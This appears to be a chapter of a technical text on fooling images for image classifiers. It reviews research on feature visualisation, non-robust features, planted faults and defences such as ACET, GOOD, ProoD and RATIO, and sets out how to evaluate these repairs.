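Nguyen and colleagues' fooling image for "baseball" has red stitching on white. The network's response shows that something in the image is enough for a confident answer when nothing else is present, but not that the network recognises real baseballs by their stitching. A photograph also contains a round outline and perhaps a glove and some grass, and the network may rely on those instead. The fooling image may even work by activating units that photographs of baseballs hardly activate.

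### Whether optimised images and photographs activate the same units

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this for feature visualisations. If a visualisation for a cat class explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs on its way through the network. They used Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations for each, with the method from *Feature Visualization*. At each layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high when the same units are the most active in both. They then put the result on a scale set by ordinary photographs:

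$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ the average between two photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 when a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 when it resembles them no more than a photograph of another class does.

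The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, the activations for a cat photograph were as similar to those for a pizza as to those for a cat visualisation. The score rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the search maximises a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues add that different activations in earlier layers can lead to similar activations in late ones.

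Visualisations might score badly only because they are out-of-distribution. To check this, the researchers recomputed the baselines with photographs from two other datasets, one with new pictures of the ImageNet classes and one with objects from none of those classes. Two photographs of the same class from either dataset were still much more alike than a visualisation and a photograph, except in the last few layers. The degree of unfamiliarity these photographs have therefore doesn't explain the result, although visualisations may be much further from the training data.

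The score describes a whole layer, and the largest layer in Inception-V1 has 802,816 values. If a few units that detect red stitching responded to both the visualisation and the photographs, but the rest of the layer responded differently, the score would stay near 0. So the test is good evidence that the network as a whole processes the two kinds of image differently, but it doesn't rule out that they share one important cue. The test also covered only one network and didn't include unconstrained fooling images, which might well score lower.

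Even a visualisation with a high score can mislead readers about what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A visualisation of a realistic cow on grass would pass the test but give the wrong impression that the unit detects cows. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

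### What a function's extremes determine

A more fundamental problem is that you can learn little about a function's other values from its highest point. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $x^{20}$ and $x^{1/20}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.5$, however, $x^{20}$ is about 0.000001 and $x^{1/20}$ is about 0.97. Someone who knew only the extremes could not tell which function they had, and their safest prediction for $x = 0.5$ would be 0.5, which is wrong by almost half the range in both cases.

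Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $f$ be the activation of a unit, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that a perfect search has found the images with the highest and lowest activation as well as both values. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no other rule $D$ for turning the extremes into predictions has a better guarantee. For every $f$ there is a function $f'$ of the same general type, with the same extremes at the same images, for which

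$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof compares two functions along the line between the extremes. One stays at the minimum until halfway and then climbs to the maximum, while the other reaches the maximum by halfway and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the full range, so any prediction is at least half the range away from one of them. ReLU networks can compute both functions exactly, so knowing that $f$ is a neural network doesn't help. A related theorem shows that knowing the extremes isn't even enough to tell for certain whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

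We can predict a function's other values from its extremes only under strong assumptions. If the function is constant, or is a straight line in a single variable, the extremes determine it completely. If we know a small enough limit on how fast the function can change, we may at least be able to tell which extreme a value is closer to. Assuming convexity lowers the unavoidable prediction error given by the theorem from half the range to a quarter, which still rules out accurate prediction.

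Even for a linear classifier, the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures and their logit gaps may not determine how it responds to other pictures. In the toy classifier with 784 weights of ±0.05, the highest possible logit gap is 19.6, for a picture that is white wherever the weight is positive and black elsewhere. Suppose a second classifier has weights with the same signs, but half of the positive weights are 0.09 and half are 0.01, and the negative weights are split in the same way. Both classifiers have the same best picture, the same worst picture and the same gaps for each. But if only the 196 pixels with a weight of 0.01 are white, the second classifier gives a gap of 1.96 and a confidence of 0.88, while the original gives a gap of 9.8 and a confidence of 0.9999.

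The ambiguity arises because each pixel has its own limit, so the best picture reveals only the signs of the weights. If the search instead limits the total squared change, the best change is proportional to the weights and also reveals their relative sizes. Geirhos and colleagues note that penalising the total squared change could make prediction reliable for linear functions, but this remedy doesn't apply to deep networks, which are not linear.

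These worst-case results show that an optimised image guarantees nothing about other inputs, but they don't show how often such images mislead people about networks trained on real data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could produce, but leave open how often it does. They also tested whether people find units that are closer to linear easier to interpret. Across 84 units, people did better when the gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search (a correlation of −0.36), but another measure of linearity showed no relationship.

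People can also deliberately build networks that produce misleading visualisations but give practically the same answers to photographs as an ordinary network. An auditor who did not train the network should therefore not rely on visualisations alone.

### Small parts of real photographs

The evidence so far gives reason for caution about applying these results to photographs, but other experiments suggest that patterns people find meaningless do matter in classifying ordinary data.

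In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from photographs instead of optimising new images. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least, to find a small set of pixels that still produced the original answer. For CIFAR10 photographs that three kinds of network classified with at least 99% confidence, an average of less than 5% of the pixels was enough to keep confidence at that level. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the image borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table.

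Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. To see whether the pixels carried real information about the class, they trained new networks on images that kept only 5% of their pixels. These are the results for one architecture, ResNet20, on CIFAR10:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
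|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% |

Four people who looked at 100 images with the selected 5% of pixels identified 19.2% on average, where guessing would give 10%.

The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks. A 5% subset of a CIFAR10 image has about 51 pixels, and there are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose them. The first network's confidence guided the choice for both the training and the test images, so the positions of the remaining pixels may encode the class it predicted. A new network that learned to infer this class from the positions would be about as accurate as the first one, which matches the reported result. The last row avoids this problem because its pixels were chosen at random, and it shows that a few scattered pixels do carry a good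 deal of information about the class.

Different networks also relied on different pixels. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained on full images was only 25.8% accurate on the same subsets. Averaging the outputs of several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, as expected if each used different cues.

The remaining pixels are unchanged, but a photograph with 95% of its pixels masked is far from the training data. The experiment therefore shows that these pixels are enough to produce the network's answer when the rest are masked, but the network may base its answer mainly on other parts of the image when the whole photograph is visible.

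### Meaningless patterns that predict real labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested directly whether patterns that people can't interpret help to classify unmodified photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

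$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature is non-robust if it predicts the label in ordinary data but a change too small for people to notice can reverse that prediction. Training for accuracy alone does not penalise a network for using such features.

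To isolate them, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph very slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that people still saw as a cat might now be labelled "dog". The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They chose the new class at random in one version and gave every image of a class the same wrong label in the other.

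| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. If the small alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing useful about real photographs. With random labels, a little information about the visible object may have leaked into the alterations. The last row rules out this explanation because the visible object was always matched with a wrong label. A network that had learned to call every cat a dog would have done worse than chance on the test photographs.

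Some adversarial examples work differently. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these experiments with similar results and then looked for examples that exploit blind spots of a single network. They gave each altered image to four more networks with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. An alteration that also changed these networks' answers probably used a pattern in the data, while one that hardly affected them probably exploited a blind spot of the original network.

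The two kinds of example also behaved differently under the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the original photograph's label 85.7% of the time. The weakest attacks relied on blind spots more often, while stronger ones mostly used patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

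These experiments concern small changes to photographs, but the same checks would be useful for fooling images. If a fooling image keeps its label under the transformations used in training, and several retrained networks give it that label too, it more likely contains a pattern that predicts the class in real data. This evidence would still be indirect, since networks with the same architecture and training data could make the same mistake.

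*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are easier to interpret than they appear in an adversarial example, and that they respond to small patterns that may look meaningless but occur together with features people can see.

Constraints that make visualisations more readable by removing noise may also remove patterns that the network uses on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

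### Predicting activations from synthetic images

Synthetic images can still help people predict how a network responds to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured this for feature maps (channels) in Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images, either synthetic images or ImageNet photographs, that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly. They then had to decide which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

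With synthetic references, participants were right 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. When they saw only one strongly activating reference, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing feature maps known for clear visualisations made no significant difference.

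The result for synthetic images is consistent with the theorem about extremes, which rules out a guarantee for all functions but not success on particular networks. However, the result overstates how well people could predict the response to a typical photograph, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing one photograph with a very high activation and one with a very low activation. In a 2021 follow-up cited by Geirhos and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that visualisations gave people a better causal understanding of a unit than simpler alternatives.

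Newer methods may narrow the gap. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of its synthetic images to those of real ones, and a study with 58 participants found them easier to interpret than images from competing methods. The paper also notes that the field lacks agreed benchmarks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asks people to describe a feature in their own words, without the help of a list of options, and uses CLIP to measure how well the description matches the images that activate the feature most. In practice, the most important comparison is still with a few strongly activating photographs, which are easy to find when a dataset is available.

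### Finding planted faults

Photographs from an existing dataset can't reveal a fault that none of them triggers, so synthetic images could be most useful for finding such faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by planting 12 faults in a ResNet50. Four were triggered by a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face, four by a change in the style of the whole image, and four by an object naturally present in the photograph. For example, the network classified 30.8% of photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

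The researchers applied nine synthesis methods to the affected classes and showed the ten best images from each method to 100 people. For each fault, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, no method led participants to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked reliably for faults triggered by style.

The constraint on the search mattered greatly. Maximising the logit of the affected class had no convincing success with Fourier coefficients but was among the better methods with a CPPN. Visualising neurons in the layer before the output was less effective than visualising the class itself. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

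Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence the answer, were not a good substitute. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map tools on images that already contained the trigger, and most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector at locating it. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also found that heat maps helped users discover biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

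*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, which trained an image generator, set a new record on the original faults. The competition also asked entrants to identify four secret objects that triggered faults. Two of the five entries named all four. One was the entry that set the record, and the other measured the network's sensitivity to a list of named concepts instead of synthesising images. The entries still failed to reveal faults triggered by style.

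Both successful entries compared the faulty network with a normal one, which someone looking for an unknown fault in a real network may not have. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so real ones are probably harder to find. But the original benchmark had only 12 faults and one form of question, so a poor score doesn't prove that a method is useless.

Another competition entry shows why a feature's absence from an optimised image is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Its developers found that maximising the logit tended to bring out the strongest ordinary features of a class and hide subtler ones, including the planted triggers. Switching to a similarity-based objective only partly solved the problem.

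### From a fooling image to a test on photographs

The "baseball" image, for example, suggests the hypothesis that red stitching makes the network more confident that an ordinary photograph shows a baseball. This is plausible, since Carter and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks, unlike people, could classify images reduced to their texture. But the fooling image repeats the stitching many times and may also contain a fine pattern that people don't notice.

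The first step is therefore to replace the synthetic stitching with stitching cut from real photographs. If the real stitching has no effect, something else in the fooling image was probably responsible for the classifier's answer. Casper and colleagues automated a similar step. Their program selects natural image patches that produce nearly the same activations as a synthetic patch, pastes them into other photographs and keeps the patches that change the classifier's answer most effectively.

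An experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Collect at least 100 baseball photographs that the network did not train on and classifies correctly.
2. Paint over the stitching with the surrounding leather. In a control copy of each photograph, paint over an equally large area of plain leather.
3. Paste real stitching onto photographs of golf balls. In a control copy, paste patches with the same colours but with the stitches scrambled.
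4. Vary the number of pasted patches to see whether the effect requires the repetition found in the fooling image.
5. Record the change in the "baseball" logit's lead over the highest other logit, and compare each edited photograph with its control.

The logit lead is the better measure here because confidence barely changes when it is already close to 100%. The control edits are just as important, since any visible edit makes a photograph slightly unusual and may lower the lead by itself.

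If removing the stitching lowers the lead much more than the control edit does, and adding it to golf balls raises the "baseball" logit, the network uses stitching in photographs like these. If only adding it has an effect, the network responds to stitching but may classify baseballs correctly without it when a glove and grass are also visible. Repeating the removal on tightly cropped baseballs would test this. If the effect appears only with many copies of the stitching, the fooling image shows the network's response to an unnatural pattern, a response that matters little for ordinary baseballs.

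Even a clear effect would not show that the network makes mistakes in practice. To show that, someone would have to find unedited photographs that the network wrongly classifies as baseballs, perhaps of other objects with red stitching.

### Which conclusions the evidence permits

The table assumes that the researchers have checked the confidence of the saved image and confirmed that people can't recognise it.

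| Conclusion | Does one confident input support it? | Reason or further test |
|---|---|---|
| This network can be almost certain about an image that people can't recognise | Yes | The image is an example |
| The network can reach this answer without a recognisable object | Yes | The image contains none |
| High confidence does not guarantee that an input resembles the training data | Yes, if the image is far from the data | One counterexample is enough |
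| The network uses this texture in photographs | Only with a test on natural data | Add and remove the texture in photographs, with control edits |
| The pattern predicts the class in real data | Only with a test on natural data | Train a new network on the pattern and test it on unmodified photographs |
| The pattern causes errors in ordinary use | Only with a test on natural data | Find unedited photographs that contain it and are misclassified |
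| The network ignores everything missing from the image | No | Missing features may still change its answer to a photograph; matching activations tests this more directly |
| A feature that doesn't appear in the image plays no part in the network's decisions | No | The search may have favoured stronger features |
| The network will respond in a particular way to some other input | No | A maximum doesn't determine the other values |
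| The network is inaccurate on ordinary photographs | No | Accuracy depends on how often it errs on a representative sample |

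## Retraining a classifier on the inputs that fooled it

Once a search has found fooling images, the simplest repair is to add them to the training data as a class of their own, retrain the network and search again. A network with 1,000 classes then has 1,001. If $P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$ is the softmax over the other 1,000 logits, the new confidence is

$$P(y \mid x) = \big(1 - P(\text{fooling} \mid x)\big)\, P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x).$$

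The classifier's confidence that an image belongs to a class falls from 0.88 to 0.11 if the new class gets a probability of 0.87, even if the other logits stay the same. The repair therefore depends on whether the classifier also puts the next search's images in the new class.

### Adding a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues trained fifteen MNIST networks in sequence, each on the original digits plus CPPN images evolved to fool the earlier networks. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it was above 98% for every network from the eighth onwards. The error rate on ordinary digits hardly changed.

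On ImageNet they retrained once, with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number in an ordinary class. Retraining did not work without this imbalance. A new CPPN search of the same length then reached a median confidence of only 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The error rate on ordinary photographs was 42.6% before and after retraining.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the retrained network 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from PicBreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had not been trained on any like them. So the network had partly learned to recognise the style of CPPN images, whether or not they showed a recognisable object. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this style is easier to learn on ImageNet because CPPN images differ more from photographs than from handwritten digits.

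"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" reports no new search with directly encoded images or gradient ascent after retraining, so the repair may not extend beyond CPPN images. The median confidence of 11.7% also doesn't mean that no CPPN images could still get confident answers. A short search can give a low median on a network that a longer search fools easily, as direct encoding did on AlexNet.

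Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 12,000 fooling images per network, 10,000 of them for training. They retrained only the last layer and kept the others frozen. These are the median confidences before and after:

| Network | CPPN evolution | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
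| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The two evolutionary searches had the same budget before and after retraining, but SPOOF's rose from 50,000 queries per class to 150,000. The last column therefore shows that confident fooling images still exist, but not how much harder they became to find. Gupta and colleagues report that retraining delayed SPOOF, and their abstract describes the tripled budget as "slightly higher".

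Direct encoding on ResNet-50 is the clear exception. Even there, the mean confidence was 16.06%, well above the median, and the search fooled the network for 35.40% of the classes.

Freezing the earlier layers limits what retraining can do. If a fooling image produces the same activations before the last layer as a photograph of a starfish, retraining the last layer can't separate the two. This may explain why the CPPN median on AlexNet fell by only seven percentage points, whereas Nguyen and colleagues lowered it to 11.7% with a similar number of added images. The two experiments also used different implementations, so the comparison isn't exact. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but their results support this only for retraining the last layer, and even then with an exception.

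### Searching for confident noise during training

A new class covers only images that someone has already found. Hein and colleagues instead made the search part of training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images $z$ to the training data and penalises confidence on them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log P(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_k \log P(k \mid z)\Big]$$

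The first term is the usual training loss. The second is lowest when all $K$ classes have a probability of $1/K$. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) replaces the second term with the worst case near each noise image:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \log P(k \mid u)\Big]$$

Half the images in each training batch are blurred noise of the same kind that Hein and colleagues used to test ordinary networks. For each noise image, the program takes 40 gradient steps that raise the classifier's confidence, without moving any pixel by more than $\epsilon = 0.3$. It then adjusts the weights to lower the confidence on the resulting image.

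To test the networks, Hein and colleagues ran a longer search of 200 steps from new noise images. The table gives the average confidence it reached and the error rate on ordinary test images:

| Training data | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | Error, ordinary training | Error, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.51% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 3.53% | 3.52% |
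| CIFAR10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 31.97% | 32.24% |

CEDA lowered confidence on unoptimised noise to the minimum on all four datasets, but on three of them, searching near the noise still found inputs with confidence of almost 1. Training on examples of noise was therefore not enough. ACET kept confidence low under the new search, with almost no loss of accuracy.

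This search used the same kind of noise and the same pixel limit as ACET's training, and ACET did less well on other tests. The CIFAR10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.764 with either ordinary training or ACET. When Hein and colleagues repeated their test with scaled-up, clipped noise, the ACET networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-100 gave no images a confidence above 95%, but the CIFAR10 network did so for 3.4% of images and the SVHN network for 50.2%.

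The toy linear classifier can't be repaired this way. Suppose training shrinks its weights until no change of up to 0.25 per pixel can raise the confidence on plain grey above 0.60, a logit gap of 0.4. No valid picture differs from grey by more than 0.5 at any pixel, so no picture, even a genuine example of the class, can have a gap above 0.8 or a confidence above 0.69. A network has to be nonlinear to stay uncertain around noise and still be confident about real images.

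### Training a generator to find them

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, use a generator to look for confident images beyond the neighbourhood of given noise samples. They adapt the generative adversarial network, in which a generator $G$ produces images and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Normally the generator learns to defeat the discriminator. Here it learns to maximise

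$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid G(z)) \,\|\, U\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\Big],$$

where $z$ is random input, $U$ gives every class the same probability and $\beta$ sets the balance. The first term is large when the classifier is confident about the generated image, and the second when the discriminator can tell that the image isn't real. Meanwhile, the classifier learns to give these images equal probabilities for all classes.

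With handwritten characters as training data, the generator produced what looked like well-defined but incomplete parts of characters. The classifier's confidence separated CIFAR10 images from images in three other datasets about 12% better, on average, than with an earlier method whose generator stays close to the training data. Sricharan and Srivastava don't report the classifier's accuracy or a new search for fooling images. The objective also doesn't reward variety, so the generator may produce only a few kinds of image, as Suhail and Sethi's did when they trained it with cross-entropy alone.

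### Provable limits on confidence

Failing to find an input that fools the classifier doesn't prove that none exists. Three methods from the University of Tübingen therefore calculate an upper limit on the classifier's confidence within a given region of inputs.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with two simple density models, one for the training data and one for a large collection of other images. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), calculates

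$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{in})\; p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\, p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + \lambda\, p(x \mid \text{out})}.$$

Each density is a sum of bell curves around 100 centres, and the curves of the "out" model are at least twice as wide. Far from all the centres, the narrower curves become negligible compared with the wider ones. For example, in one dimension, a curve of width 1 is about $10^{-16}$ times as high as one of width 2 at a distance of 10 from their shared centre. The confidence therefore approaches $1/K$ far from the training data, which ordinary ReLU networks can't guarantee. The same formula limits the confidence within a ball around any image.

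Meinke and Hein chose balls around 200 noise images in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 10% of the minimum, or below 0.11 for ten classes. For each of ten methods, they then searched these balls for images that received higher confidence than a typical test image. The search succeeded every time against an ordinary network, at most 3.5% of the time against ACET, and never against CCU. The comparison favours CCU because the balls were chosen to fit its guarantee. CCU had a higher error rate than the ordinary network, at 5.8% versus 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% versus 23.3% on CIFAR-100.

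The density models are too simple to separate one kind of photograph from another, so CCU's guarantee is useful around noise but not around real images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) addresses this with GOOD, which calculates limits from the network's weights. If each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, its value lies between $x - \epsilon$ and $x + \epsilon$. To find the highest possible value of a unit in the next layer, GOOD multiplies positive weights by the upper ends of these ranges and negative weights by the lower ends. It repeats this layer by layer until it has an upper limit on every difference between two logits. Training then lowers the largest of these limits on out-of-distribution photographs.

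The limits can be loose because the calculation ignores how units depend on each other. If one unit computes $t$ and another computes $-t$, their sum is always zero, but the calculation allows for a sum as large as $2\epsilon$. The looseness grows with depth, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks. In the 2020 tests, GOOD's CIFAR10 accuracy was 90.1%, which matched an ordinarily trained network of the same design. But a standard ResNet-18 reaches 95%, so using GOOD instead lowers accuracy by about five percentage points.

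Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of this cost with a method called ProoD. A small network with calculated limits estimates the probability $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ that an image belongs to the training distribution, and a separate classifier of any design chooses the class:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(\text{in} \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - P(\text{in} \mid x)\big)$$

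If the small network's output provably stays below 0.2 in some region, then with ten classes the confidence can't exceed 0.28 there, however certain the classifier is. Because the small network's final weights are all negative, the confidence also falls to $1/K$ far from the data in almost every direction.

Meinke and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR10, with house numbers as out-of-distribution images. The detection score is the probability that a random CIFAR10 image gets a higher confidence than a random house number, and tossing a coin would score 50%. For the last two columns, every house number may change by up to 0.01 per pixel to raise the confidence:

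| Method | Accuracy | Detection, unaltered images | Detection under attack | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| GOOD (80% version) | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

Outlier exposure works like CEDA but uses a large collection of photographs instead of noise. The 80% version of GOOD applies its worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers that are easiest to separate from the training data.

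ProoD keeps the accuracy of an ordinary network, but its guaranteed score is barely better than chance. On smoothed noise, which resembles low-frequency fooling images more closely, its score fell from 99.9% to 38.8% under attack. Detectors also need a threshold in practice, and Meinke and colleagues found that when it accepts 95% of ordinary images, none of the methods they tested could give a useful guarantee about how many altered outliers would pass.

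These guarantees also cover only small regions. Changing each pixel of a plain grey image by up to 0.01 can raise the toy classifier's confidence to at most 0.60, so it provably stays uncertain within that limit even without repair. But a change of 0.056 per pixel is enough to reach 0.90. Searches for fooling images can usually use any valid pixel values, so a certificate for changes of 0.01 around selected images doesn't rule out fooling images outside those regions.

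### Why adversarial training makes the images recognisable

Adversarial training, which makes metamers easier to recognise, also changes what gradient ascent produces. A linear classifier shows why. Let $\mu_i$ be the average amount by which pixel $i$ is brighter than mid-grey in class A, and suppose it is darker by the same amount in class B. If an attacker can move every pixel by $\epsilon$, the average score in favour of the correct class falls to

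$$\sum_i \big(w_i \mu_i - \epsilon\,|w_i|\big).$$

When $w_i$ has the same sign as $\mu_i$, the pixel contributes $|w_i|\,(|\mu_i| - \epsilon)$ to the score. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a pixel in a pen stroke with $\mu_i = 0.4$ still raises the score, but a pixel only faintly correlated with the class, with $\mu_i = 0.02$, lowers it. Training under attack therefore pushes the faint pixel's weight towards zero. Because the search uses the weights to choose which pixels to change, it now mostly changes those where the classes visibly differ, and the image starts to look like the class.

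Something similar seems to happen in deep networks. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) cites earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Santurkar and colleagues, in which changing an input enough to alter an adversarially trained network's answer made features of the new class appear. In an ordinary network, the same search produced high confidence but only high-frequency noise.

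Adversarial training doesn't remove fooling images, however. Augustin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were still highly confident about out-of-distribution images that had no features of the predicted class. Their method, RATIO, therefore applies adversarial training to both ordinary images and outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon_i} L\big(y,\, x+\delta\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon_o} L\big(U,\, x+\delta\big)\Big]$$

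Here $L$ is the cross-entropy between the desired probabilities and the network's output. The first term asks for the correct label even after the worst small change, and the second asks for equal probabilities for all classes. These are the results for CIFAR10:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on outliers | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 1.6% |
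| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 84.3% |

ACET's accuracy under attack is surprising because it never trains on altered CIFAR10 images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore spurious patterns in outliers carries over to ordinary images. ACET was hard to train, though. They could not get good results with the larger network, so they used a smaller one, and they left ACET out of the CIFAR-100 comparison.

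RATIO lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.1 on CIFAR-100, from 81.5% to 74.4%. Its detection score under attack on CIFAR-100 is only 54.5%. Augustin and colleagues report that RATIO's confidence tends to become high only after features of the class have appeared. If people can recognise those features without being told the label, the search no longer produces fooling images, even though it still reaches high confidence.

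### How to judge a repair

Testing a repaired network requires a new search designed to defeat the repair, because the old fooling images test only whether the network has learned those examples. The new search should optimise the score that the whole system uses. For ProoD, this means optimising the combined probability, since an image that makes the classifier certain may still have a low $P(\text{in} \mid x)$.

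Gradient searches can fail on networks trained to be uncertain about outliers, because the output can be completely flat around these images. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the search fails even if a confident image is nearby. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that on MNIST, the random first step of a standard attack often moved the image into a flat region. Meinke and colleagues therefore started from several versions of each image, including one with reduced contrast, and added a search that needs no gradients. Images found on another network are also useful.

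Estimates of robustness can change greatly from one evaluation to the next. ACET's detection score for house numbers under attack was 88.0% in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests but 4.6% in Meinke and colleagues' later tests. The later tests used a stronger attack, but that may not explain the whole difference, because the networks also had a different design and different training outliers. But Meinke and colleagues also attacked previously published ACET networks and found them much less robust than their developers had claimed.

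The new search should use several encodings, including some not used in retraining. For a network retrained on CPPN images, these should include at least gradient ascent, direct encoding, SPOOF and low-frequency patterns. Recognisable drawings are a useful control, because a network that rejects everything in an unfamiliar style may appear to be fixed.

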